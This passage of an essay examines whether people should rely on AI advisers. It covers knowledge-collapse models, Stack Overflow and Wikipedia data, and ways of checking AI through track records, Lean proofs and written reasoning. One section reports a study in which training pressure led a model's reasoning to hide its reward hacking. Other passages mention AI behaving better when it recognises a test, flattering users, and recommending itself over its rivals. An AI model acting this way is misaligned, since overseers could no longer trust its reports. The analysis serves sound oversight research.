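This is a strong objection to the claim of complete collapse, but the fixed amount may shrink over time. If AI takes over the cases that juniors learn from, there may be fewer senior experts in 30 years. Those experts would also have to keep up with a changing field, which is harder if they no longer see patients.

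### If AI adds to general knowledge

The model's most important assumption is that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its weakest point and cite AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. The mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026, which came after their appraisal, make the assumption untenable for mathematics.

Acemoglu and his co-authors do consider AI that creates knowledge. They say it can do so where a machine can check the results, as in games and formal proofs, and they add its contribution, *S*, to the stock:

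*X*′ = 1 / (*D* + 1/(*X* + *cNe* + *S*))

This is mathematically the same as adding Robbins's senior experts. An AI that supplied 1% of what people used to contribute would therefore also bring success to 77%, and one that supplied 10% would bring it to 87%. For a fixed *S*, more accurate advice still reduces both people's effort and the stock of knowledge. But an AI that gives better advice will often be better at research too. If *S* grows fast enough as *A* increases, better AI leaves society with more general knowledge, even if people contribute almost nothing.

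AI can also help people share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi mention a clinician who uses AI to turn a difficult case into a publishable report, and a developer who uses it to turn a quick fix into documentation. Both may contribute more to shared knowledge even if they think less about the problem.

They also say that the model predicts worse AI advice as human knowledge shrinks. Their simplified version may imply this, but the original equations keep the AI's precision constant, so the advice stays good while people lose the knowledge they need to use it. If the advice did get worse, people would have more reason to think for themselves, which would slow the collapse.

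The idea that accurate advice becomes useless is less convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. In the model, AI tells people about their own case, and they must combine this with general knowledge to decide what to do. But a patient can take the right antibiotic without knowing what bacteria are. If AI supplies the finished decision, the AI must have the general knowledge, and what people know themselves matters less. Some person or system would still have to keep the AI's knowledge up to date.

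Under the equations, knowledge that nobody understands can count as part of the shared stock. *X* is how precisely people can estimate the general quantity, so a discovery counts if it helps them do that. A programmer can benefit from a faster matrix-multiplication method by installing it, even if nobody can explain why it works. If a computer verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could use the result in their own work without understanding the proof.

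People need more understanding to adapt a discovery than to use it. Suppose an AI finds that a pattern of blood results predicts which patients a drug will help, but nobody knows why. Doctors can use the rule at once, but when a new strain of the disease appears, they will not know whether the rule still holds. If the AI cannot tell them, they will have to start again. A theorem does not go out of date like this, so unexplained results are a safer addition to mathematics than to medicine. Some unexplained results, like the 3-SAT proof, become ordinary human knowledge quite quickly.

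The model therefore fits best where AI gives accurate advice on individual cases but discovers little general knowledge. This could describe much of professional work in the intermediate-period scenario. In the uneven scenario, AI contributions can make up for lost human effort in fields where results are easy to check. In other fields, shared knowledge is more at risk once AI advice becomes accurate enough for people to stop working things out. In the obsolescence scenario, AI could maintain shared knowledge by itself, so collapse would be unlikely, although people might understand very little of that knowledge.

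### AI that learns from beliefs it has influenced

In the knowledge-collapse model, each contribution contains some new observation, but real contributions increasingly contain AI output. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI has written a growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles. An AI system trained on those articles may treat its own earlier answers as independent evidence.

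Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person starts with one noisy observation of the same quantity and gets no further evidence. The best possible estimate is the average of all the observations. But people see only one another's opinions, and each person repeatedly replaces their own with a weighted average of what others think.

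An AI then joins in. Its output at each step is

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

and everyone gives that output some weight in their own next opinion. Eventually they all agree. The AI has helped if they agree on something closer to the true average than they would have without it.

Even without AI, a large group can have too much influence. If one group in a society is twice the size of the other, it should get two-thirds of the weight, because it made two-thirds of the observations. But if people talk mostly within their own group, the larger group's weight approaches four-fifths, because the number of connections inside a group grows with the square of its size. If the AI's training gives the larger group more than four-fifths of the weight and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI always makes the final answer worse. Training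 that favours the smaller group isn't a reliable solution, because when people rely on the AI only a little, such training helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high ones.

When ρ is small, the AI updates quickly and mostly repeats what people currently believe, including whatever their group and the AI itself have already exaggerated. The main result is that below some value of ρ, practically no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of societies considered, while above it, some choices do. A fast-updating AI can still help a particular society, but its designers cannot count on this without knowing how segregated the society is and how much each group relies on the AI. The range covered by the proof includes very segregated societies. With a two-to-one majority, people in the most segregated of them are over 40 times as likely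 to be connected to someone in their own group.

Several local AIs, each trained on one subject by the people who know it, can improve beliefs about every subject they cover. Suppose one group knows about local hospitals and another about local factories. If only the first group trains an AI on hospital questions, and only the second trains another on factory questions, people's beliefs about both subjects improve compared with having no AI. If a single AI that weights the groups the same way on every subject replaces these two, beliefs about at least one subject become worse than they were with the local AIs.

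This result assumes that somebody knows which group to listen to on each subject. It also assumes a rather crude single AI, whereas a large language model can rely on doctors about medicine and on engineers about bridges. The argument about feedback seems more robust, because it applies to any AI that cannot tell new evidence from its own earlier output repeated back to it. It is weaker where AI learns from a proof checker or an experiment.

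### Whether people are contributing less

The clearest data come from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), the number of new questions per month peaked at 207,204 in March 2014 and had fallen by more than 99% by July 2026.

The decline began before ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Annual questions had already fallen from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, and new users had long complained about hostile moderation. The fall then became much steeper, with 788,512 questions in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025. If questions had kept falling at their 2020–2022 rate, there would have been about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number.

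AI may not account for the whole difference. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, notes that the site's moderators went on strike in 2023 and that its policy on AI content changed. A study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues provides stronger evidence by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Kallel and El Louadi report that the study found a relative fall of about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release.

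Fewer questions don't necessarily mean less new knowledge, because many questions repeat old ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which Neha Sharma and Simin Li counted a question as novel if it combined topic labels that had never appeared together. In the months after ChatGPT's release, novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month, while other questions fell by 13.4%. People seemed to be asking AI about routine problems while still asking each other about unusual ones.

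That pattern cannot have lasted. A rise of 1,672 novel questions, or 3.9%, implies that the site had been receiving about 43,000 a month. In July 2026 it received only 1,442 questions of any kind, so even if all were novel, the number of novel questions had fallen by about 97%.

What has replaced them is less clear. Programmers may be solving new problems with AI and telling nobody, which is the loss that the knowledge-collapse model describes. They may also be sharing solutions elsewhere, such as in their software's documentation. Some of the knowledge is presumably in their conversations with AI, which the companies that run the systems may learn from but other programmers cannot read.

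Wikipedia has changed much less. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* (2025) reports that page views by people from March to August 2025 were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. AI search summaries explain only part of the drop. Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026) describes a University of Washington paper which found that Google's summaries had reduced visits from search to Wikipedia by about 5%, although Google disputes the measure. The Pew Research Center also counted more than 88 billion views of Wikipedia by crawlers, AI bots and other software in 2025.

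A fall in Wikipedia's readership matters for shared knowledge mainly if it leads to fewer editors. To look for this effect, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 to write articles on 2,206 subjects with recently created Wikipedia pages, then compared pages that closely resembled the AI's version with pages that did not. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the similar pages lost views relative to the others. They may also have lost edits, but that difference was not statistically significant in most comparisons.

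Among pages up to six months old, activity on those that resembled ChatGPT's output stayed about the same while activity on the others rose, so the relative loss was not quite an absolute decline. The knowledge-collapse paper cites this study as evidence that people read and write less where ChatGPT can replace Wikipedia, a stronger claim than the editing results support.

A longer study, *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), examined English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 and found little sign that AI has changed how people edit. Discussion and rule-making had declined relative to article writing, and a shrinking core of editors did a growing share of the governance. These trends began long before ChatGPT, and its release made little lasting difference to them. The data end before editors decided in March 2026 to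 block AI-written content, so they cannot show whether the ban has increased human writing.

The two sites may differ because people contribute to them for different reasons. A programmer posts a question to get a broken program fixed, and an AI can fix it sooner. Wikipedia's editors already know what they are writing about, so an AI that answers questions takes away less of their reason to write. This fits the knowledge-collapse model, in which AI reduces contributions that are by-products of solving one's own problem. But Lyu and colleagues warn that contributors may react more slowly than readers, and some of Wikipedia's future editors would have started out by reading it.

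## How people can tell whether an AI adviser deserves trust

Before people stop working things out for themselves, they need a way to know that the AI's advice is good. But the better an AI adviser becomes, the harder its advice is to check. A physician can catch many mistakes in a system that is about as good as she is. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, almost every disagreement will be due to her own mistake, and she will struggle to tell whether the system is really that accurate or only seems to be.

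Asking the system whether to trust it would tell her almost nothing. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it is trustworthy after it says yes = odds before × Pr(yes | trustworthy) / Pr(yes | untrustworthy)

A trustworthy system would probably answer yes, but so would an untrustworthy one trained by its developers to sound reliable. If both answer yes 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a yes doesn't change the odds that the system is trustworthy. She would learn more if it answered that it often gets this disease wrong, because developers have little reason to train a system to make itself look unreliable. If she asked another AI, she would have to decide whether to trust that one too, much as Hardwig's patient had to rely on other physicians to rank the cardiologists.

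To tell whether an AI adviser deserves trust, people need evidence that does not depend on the adviser's word and that someone less able than the adviser can assess. For example, a chess beginner cannot judge a grandmaster's moves but can see who won.

### What a track record covers

People can check how often biopsies confirm a system's diagnoses without understanding how the system reaches them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, borrow a comparison with drugs from the philosopher Alex London. Doctors can have good reason to prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, if well-run trials show that it is effective.

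People need a long record to rule out rare mistakes. If a system answers 300 randomly chosen questions without an error, people can be 95% confident that it errs less than about 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance of doing so well (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that it errs less than once in 10,000 questions, they would need about 30,000 answers with no errors. Developers also replace their models often, and the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

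Even a very long track record on one kind of question may be weak evidence of how well an AI will answer another kind. Lack and colleagues describe a "fallacy of composition", in which people see an AI do well at a narrow task and infer that it is broadly competent. A program that detects pneumonia on chest scans may do badly with rarer diseases or with scans from another population. The mistake is easy to make because a person who can do one of these tasks can often do the others. But Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on philosophical arguments in August and did about as well as guessing on research proposals.

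In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests a way to extend a track record to questions that nobody can score yet. People would study forecasts for the next one to 12 months to learn which kinds of argument, and which ways of consulting an AI, tend to produce accurate forecasts, then apply those lessons to forecasts for later years. He wants lessons that people can understand, such as that arguments from analogy do badly. If all they had was an unintelligible 100,000-word prompt that happened to work, they could not tell whether it would work for the more distant future.

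Finnveden also proposes having a team make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to test whether the people it advises notice. If they ended up with terrible forecasts, they should assume that a dishonest AI could mislead them about the distant future too. It might also mislead them about the near future in rare, high-stakes situations that it could recognise. A hospital could confirm thousands of ordinary diagnoses without learning how its system would behave in such a situation.

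### What a proof checker leaves to people

People can trust a formal proof without trusting whoever or whatever wrote it. The most ambitious example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

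Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's mathematicians and engineers directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. It exposed many errors in the published arguments, mostly typing mistakes, errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also had to resolve 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy than these. The most substantial concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved that step by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

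The flaw had stood for nearly 40 years, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). The Chinese outlet also says that Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but mathematicians filled one important gap only in 2004, with a 1,221-page proof. Few people can have checked all of this themselves. Most mathematicians who used the theorem must have relied on the authors' reputations and the fact that nothing had gone wrong so far. They were right about the theorem, although part of its proof was faulty.

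The new proof leaves people much less to check, but they have not finished checking what remains. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about formal mathematics, explains that the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families on the list. As of November, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those groups' definitions.

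The author thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument sounds circular but has some force, because if the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean should reject any proof of it. But a proof wouldn't reveal extra groups on the list, because a theorem that allows them is easier to prove.

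Some mismatches are obvious to anyone who reads the code. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its October theorems, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers settles a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily think the proof covered the conjecture.

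Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a much larger one. Lean had a bug this year that could have let it accept a false proof. This is a good reason to run important proofs through several independently written checkers, as volunteers did with the Riemann hypothesis.

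A checked theorem may also come with a written proof that nobody has checked. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result even though the original argument was still wrong.

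Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. For example, one step in the written proof controls a function with four extra derivatives, whereas the Lean version needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The theorem holds either way, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument should review it as they would any other proof.

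Most advice cannot be stated as a theorem. Before Lean could help the hospital committee choose between nurses and screening, somebody would have to define a good outcome and supply the facts, and the committee is likely to disagree about both.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Language models often write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in words, before they answer. If those steps showed what drove the answer, people could check them for mistakes and shortcuts.

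Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Google studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. It used a small training run, not part of any product, that also put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

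Someone relying on the reasoning to catch these shortcuts would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate, so the pressure probably caused the change. A model's reasoning is better evidence if nobody has trained it to look good, but users can't tell from reading it whether this has happened. They have to trust the developer or someone who has inspected the training.

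Lack and colleagues worry more about how a model's reasoning affects the people who read it. They argue that a chain of thought makes the model appear to think, and so makes it seem like something a person could defer to. They expect that people are then likely to defer if they also believe the model knows more than they do. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and they do not claim that seeing the reasoning always increases deference.

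In some experiments, AI explanations made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations. In another, an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants assumed that "the model must know something I don't". A study of skin diagnosis found that explanations made lay people more likely to accept AI advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

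Lack and colleagues conclude that people should avoid asking models for reasons at all, which seems too strong. An explanation can be a poor account of how the model reached its answer and still be a good argument. If an AI cites a negative tuberculosis test as evidence for lymphoma, the physician can look up the result and decide how much it matters, however the AI reached its diagnosis. A patient without medical training would find that much harder, so stated reasons are most useful to the people best able to judge for themselves.

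### Whether agreement between AIs is evidence

People who cannot assess an answer might ask several AIs and see whether they agree. Suppose three AIs are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and all three give the same answer, it is right 99.9% of the time. But if all three share half of their errors, their unanimous answer is right only 94% of the time, which is not much better than asking one AI.

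Finnveden suggests that groups with different political affiliations could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the AIs converge. If the government's AI and the opposition's AI both concluded that a tax had reduced employment, people could be fairly sure that neither side had simply built in its preferred answer. But both AIs might have learned the same mistaken economics, because developers with different motives can still train on much the same text.

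Developers could also use one AI to judge another, but the judge might be wrong too. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research group Forethought, asks how to ensure that small errors in the first AI judges shrink rather than compound as those judges help to build later ones, but leaves the question open. Errors seem more likely to shrink if developers regularly use experiments or real outcomes to correct the judges.

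### Whose interests the adviser serves

An AI could be right about almost everything and still mislead people on the few subjects where someone gains from it.

Users' preferences can make an AI adviser less trustworthy. Training that rewards the answers people like can produce an AI that tells a worried patient a lump is probably harmless, whereas a good doctor looks after the patient's health even when the patient would rather hear something else.

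Developers' interests can also affect an AI's advice. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* points out that a company could train an AI to increase company profits without recognising that this might also bias the AI's answers. Some people hope that honest AI advisers would warn governments if AI development became too dangerous, but AI companies have an incentive to train such warnings away.

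Some distortion would be deliberate. Governments and companies have long used propaganda, and Forethought thinks AI will give them better opportunities to use it. If most people learn about the world through a few AI systems, influencing those systems may be much easier than influencing each person separately.

It is hard to see a bias in a single answer, but comparing answers may reveal it. Finnveden suggests several tests that independent evaluators could run:

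- ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they touch on a subject the AI might want to mislead people about, such as its developer's business;
- check whether the AI contradicts itself when it talks to different audiences;
- see whether people get worse at answering questions on a subject after they discuss related ones with the AI.

A hospital could test an AI adviser for commercial bias by describing the same patient twice and changing only which company makes the drug under consideration. If the recommendation changed, the hospital would have good reason to be suspicious, even if it did not know which drug was better. But the test would miss a tendency to overprescribe every brand, and an AI that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

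Finnveden also suggests making it illegal to pay developers for favourable treatment by their AIs. He is more cautious about banning false statements by AI. Such a law could do good if judges applied it fairly and only to blatant falsehoods, but it could also become a political weapon.

### Whether early mistakes would correct themselves

People who choose a bad adviser now may find it harder to choose a better one later. Forethought argues that good ways of finding the truth tend to reinforce themselves, because people with accurate information and good tools are better at recognising which other sources and tools are good. Bad ones reinforce themselves too. Cults, for example, often make members cut off friends and relatives who question the group, so members hear fewer reasons to leave.

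AI adds some new feedback loops. New models learn partly from earlier models' output, and early systems shape what users expect and therefore what companies can sell. Forethought calls one danger "trust lock-in", where a mediocre adviser could win people's trust before better ones exist, then keep it by recommending itself and criticising its rivals.

A simple calculation shows how much outside evidence matters. Suppose 80% of people start with the worse of two AI advisers, and each adviser recommends itself. If people ask only their own adviser which to use, nobody switches. If 10% of the worse adviser's remaining users look at independent tests and switch each year, its share of all users falls below 10% after 20 years. If only 1% do, the same fall takes more than 200 years.

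Forethought concedes that some forces push the other way. Improving people's understanding takes continued effort, and people who are already well informed may stop making it. Propagandists need willing helpers, and the more they distort, the more opposition they provoke. When lying becomes common, people trust less and find new ways to check what they hear, though liars then become more sophisticated. Both directions also have limits, since some questions are too complex to settle and people are not infinitely suggestible. People can also compare what they are told with what they see or with what people in other countries say.

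Forethought thinks AI could weaken these forces. Someone who wants to spread propaganda could use AI instead of human helpers, who might refuse. AI could also change what people read faster than they or their institutions can adapt. People in a closed bubble, where an AI filters everything they see, may have little contact with outsiders who could correct them. Finnveden adds in *Project ideas* that if things get bad enough, people may no longer have the judgement to switch to something better.

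This is a plausible account of how bad advice could last, but it does not show that bad advice will last. Some of the historical examples support the account and others count against it, and people who choose a poor AI adviser today can still read other advisers' answers. The risk of lock-in would be greater if a few advisers filtered most of what people read, including reviews of other advisers.

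Starting early may also help. Finnveden suggests that people may be more willing to support powerful new ways of finding the truth before they know what the results will be, since most people expect the truth to support what they already believe. Once a political party learns that an AI's answers contradict its main policy, it has a reason to reject the AI, but it might accept the same AI if it had agreed in advance how to test it.

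### How much checking a handover would need

People could be justified in relying on an AI's answers without checking most of them. In the earlier example, 300 correct answers were enough to show that the error rate was probably below 1%. That holds whether the system answers 10,000 questions or ten million, as long as people choose the sample at random and the system can't predict which answers they will check. They would need a new sample whenever the developer changed the model or people started using it for something else.

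With formal proofs, a few people can do the checking for everyone. If three experts separately read the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the classification, which Lean could not check, and found nothing wrong, other mathematicians could reasonably rely on them, though they would still be deferring to the experts' judgement.

Questions about strategy or values would need far more human judgement, since there may be no outcome to compare a sample with. Forethought notes that developers can use people's judgements instead, but these become relatively more expensive as AI takes over the rest of the work. An hour of an expert's time may then cost more than thousands of AI-written analyses, and companies will be tempted to buy less of it when there is more to check. Forethought suggests collecting some of these judgements now, because people can't speed up much as AI gets faster. It also wants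 outsiders to be able to inspect how AI advisers work. Organisations that cannot afford to build such systems could still publish evaluations of them.

How long people need to keep checking depends on which scenario comes true. In the intermediate-period scenario, specialists could usually tell whether an AI was reporting existing knowledge correctly, and people could hand over a wide range of routine questions on the strength of sampled answers. In the uneven scenario, people could hand over one subject at a time. A hospital might rely on AI for diagnoses that a biopsy soon confirms, while physicians still chose treatments whose effects take ten years to appear. Even for diagnoses, somebody would have to watch for the exceptions in Lange's rule, such as patients unlike those in the tests.

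In the obsolescence scenario, people would eventually be unable to assess much of what AI told them. They could still count obvious failures, such as collapsed bridges. For the rest, they would depend on AI judges, and their trust in those judges would ultimately rest on tests that people ran while they could still recognise the right answers. If AI improves as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects, people may have only a few years left to run some of those tests.

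## Reasons to think for yourself that do not depend on being more accurate

Suppose people ran every test they could and found AI more accurate than any person on every question of fact. A physician would then know that her hospital's system was better than she was at diagnosing disease, predicting how a treatment would go and recognising which cases it was likely to get wrong. Suppose too that other AI systems caught its rare mistakes better than she could. She might still have reasons to think about her patients' cases for herself, but they would have to be different from most of the reasons she has today.

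People often treat the remaining reasons for a doctor to think for herself as one. Thinking could be good for her, whatever happens to the patient. The patient or the public might have a right to have her make certain decisions herself. Or her thinking might still change what happens. An argument can establish one of these reasons without establishing the other two.

### Understanding why something is true

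A person can know that something is true without understanding why. In a 2009 paper on moral testimony, the philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a patient has lymphoma can explain the diagnosis in their own words, work it out from the evidence and reach the right answer when the evidence is slightly different. The patient's son may know that his father has lymphoma, and even which findings point to it, because the physician told him. But he couldn't say what the same findings would suggest in someone recently exposed to tuberculosis.

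Linda Zagzebski, who thinks people should take a good deal on authority, agrees that nobody can give another person understanding. At most, a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which a student is likely to reach it.

But AI can teach, and a tutor that knew every field and never ran out of examples might give people more understanding than they have ever had. Understanding also requires the right answer. A physician with an elegant explanation of why her patient has tuberculosis does not understand his illness if he has lymphoma, so an AI's diagnosis may be the best place for her to start.

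Even the best tutor can't do the learning for the student, though. The Turkish students who practised with ordinary ChatGPT had plenty of help with the answers and did worse on the test. The argument from understanding is therefore a reason to work through what an AI says, but not a reason to avoid asking it.

Much of the practical value of being able to think for yourself lies in coping when the evidence changes, and an AI that was always available would cope better. The remaining reason is the wish to understand for its own sake. Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, describes discovering that his most creative idea was essentially the same as a construction from a distant branch of mathematics. Two decades later he still considers that moment the high point of his career, because of the "sudden flash of meaning" when he saw that the two matched. He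 doesn't much care whether the idea was original. He says a good language model might have spotted the match first and beaten him to the result. Presumably he could still have had the flash when he came to see why the match held.

Some truths may be too complicated for anyone to take in. If survival after a treatment depends on 400 measurements that all affect one another, AI can teach a physician only a simplified version. People also have limited time. The value of understanding gives the physician a good reason to understand some things well, but it doesn't give her a reason to choose blood cancers over, say, musical harmony.

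### What learning does to the learner

In a 2024 essay for Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd asks whether anyone should want to live in a fully automated society, even if we could get there by magic, with no disruption or harm. She has doubts because of what human learning offers. People value AI for its outputs, she argues, and most don't care how it produces them. But they rightly value human learning apart from its outputs, because it teaches them to tolerate frustration and uncertainty, examine their prejudices and work with people who think differently. Mudd's *From Technocentrism to Humanism* bases a similar argument on Kant, holding that human reason develops as part of a society's emancipation, and that a society that forgot how to learn would lose virtues that no amount of automation could replace.

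Mudd's 2024 essay also describes ChatGPT as a producer of statistically probable text, unlike a human, who seeks explanations. That description of AI's abilities is badly out of date now that models prove famous conjectures. But her claim about learning would hold even if AI explained everything better than people could.

It is less clear that the virtues require this kind of learning. People also become patient and self-critical by raising children, playing in an orchestra or caring for a sick relative, and plenty of learned people are intolerant. Perhaps the virtues require effort and contact with people who disagree, rather than working out facts that a machine already has. Mudd could answer that people surrounded by shortcuts will choose effort less often, but the evidence for that prediction is mixed. Many students hand over their homework to AI, while Go professionals have improved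 since programs overtook them.

If Mudd is right, a school has good reason to make its pupils do things that AI does better, because the pupils would benefit even if nobody else used their answers.

### Taking moral views on trust

Philosophers disagree about why it seems odder to defer about values than about facts. In one of Hills's examples, Eleanor realises that eating meat raises moral questions, but instead of thinking about them, she concludes that it is wrong because a friend she knows to be reliable says so. In 2014 the philosopher Robert Howell imagined an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question, and asked why its users would still seem to be missing something.

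One explanation for the unease about moral deference is that nobody can tell who the moral experts are, since no test can confirm a moral view as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. This is a serious worry about AI, but it concerns accuracy, and people feel uneasy about Google Morals even if they suppose it is always right. Hills explains the unease by appealing to the importance of acting for the right reasons. A physician who tells a patient the truth only because an app told her to does the right thing, but she is not responding to the patient's interest in knowing. Howell puts more weight on character. People who borrow a moral belief don't usually acquire the feelings and habits that go with it, so Eleanor might believe eating meat is wrong and feel nothing when she passes a lorry full of pigs.

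Defenders of moral deference think these concerns matter less when other people could get hurt. David Enoch's example, also from 2014, is a person who tends to support his country's wars and later regret it, while a friend tends to judge them correctly from the start. If he trusts himself again, he is more likely to support an unjust war, and the people it kills gain nothing from his having thought it through. The same reasoning applies to the physician. Suppose an AI adviser would choose rightly in 90 of 100 hard cases about whether to break a patient's confidence, and she would choose rightly in 75. By relying on herself, she would wrong 15 more people. Paulina Sliwa, another defender, points out that people often and sensibly ask their friends for moral advice, especially when self-interest may be clouding their judgement.

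Enoch seems right about what the physician should do in those 100 cases. Hills's argument still gives her a reason to find out afterwards why the adviser's choice was right, and deferring doesn't prevent that.

*Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which supports people who build AI, sets out and then rejects a case for deferring to AI much more widely. People care more about one identifiable victim than about thousands of statistical ones. Their moral intuitions evolved in small tribes and are poorly suited to a complex society. They fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change, and they eat and drink more than they themselves think wise. If an AI did better on all these counts, the argument goes, people would have a duty to defer to it. Adam Smith, Kant and John Rawls also asked people to imagine a more impartial standpoint than their own,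 but in this case the AI would take that standpoint for them and give them its verdict.

The essay's best reply is about how anyone would know that the AI did better. The case for deferring rests partly on the claim that people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like. If that is true, they also have no good grounds for choosing the rule the AI should follow, such as maximising expected value. Greater factual accuracy doesn't solve this. An AI could predict exactly who would die under each of two health policies without settling whether it is worse to lose one child or five people in their nineties. But people that confused can't put much trust in their own moral views either, so the reply supports caution about handing moral questions to any one adviser more than it supports moral self-reliance.

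A *Book Review* of Yuk Hui's *Kant Machine* (2026) identifies the immediate danger as overburdened people handing over moral discernment to a fluent system. Enoch's argument covers hard cases in which someone has good evidence that the adviser is better. A tired physician might apply it without such evidence to every case that made her uncomfortable, and in time she might stop noticing which cases raised a moral question.

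### Living by someone else's conclusions

In an essay about people who constantly ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude what to do, Cosmos Institute objects that a good life is not a set of outcomes. Even if Claude always picked the better job or the better friend, people who never had to choose would not develop as agents, and their lives would not express their own commitments. John Stuart Mill made a similar complaint in *On Liberty* in 1859, writing that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life for him needs no faculty except "the ape-like one of imitation".

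Suppose a patient with lymphoma can have a harsh treatment with a 40% chance of recovery or a gentle one with a 25% chance. An AI that has read years of his messages can predict, with 95% accuracy, which he would choose after a week's reflection. Accepting the prediction would save him the week, but he would miss talking to his wife and working out what he wanted to do with the time he had left. If he were unconscious, the prediction might be the best way to respect his wishes.

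Critics of this ideal of authorship say that nobody writes their own life alone. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who denied that autonomy is "a watertight frontier against everything else" and called it an ongoing process. People get their religion, tastes and ambitions largely from others. A nun who vows obedience lets her superior decide where she will live and work, yet few people would say her life isn't her own.

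The nun can claim to be the author of her life because she took the vow for reasons she can give, and she could leave. One reader of the Cosmos essay commented that someone who says "Chat told me to" still chose to trust the tool. People can therefore ask an AI for advice every day and remain the authors of their lives, provided they keep deciding whether to follow it and would notice if the arrangement stopped suiting them. Someone who has drifted into doing whatever Claude suggests has a weaker claim to authorship than the nun.

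It is also hard to say which decisions a person should keep. Cosmos Institute's *A World Unobserved* separates tasks, such as arithmetic and navigation, from judgement, and presents handing over tasks as much less worrying. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, distinguishes technology that harmfully displaces human mental work from technology that enhances or neutrally replaces it. But the same activity can fall on either side of such a line. Planning a route is a chore for a delivery driver but may be much of the pleasure for someone walking across Spain. People would have to judge for themselves which decisions they care about making.

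The Cosmos essay holds that the freedom to choose badly is part of what makes a choice meaningful, and it accepts that some bad choices will end in loss. Such losses are easier to accept when they fall on the person who made the choice. The physician's patients do not owe her a chance to develop as an agent at the risk of their health. Authorship is therefore mainly a reason for people to make their own choices about their own lives, and even there someone might happily let an AI manage their pension.

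### Who has to answer for a decision

If a treatment fails and the patient dies, his widow may ask the physician to explain the decision. Most people think that whoever decides for others must be able to explain their decisions and take the blame if the explanation is bad. An AI system can produce an explanation, but it can't be punished with the loss of a medical licence, as a physician can.

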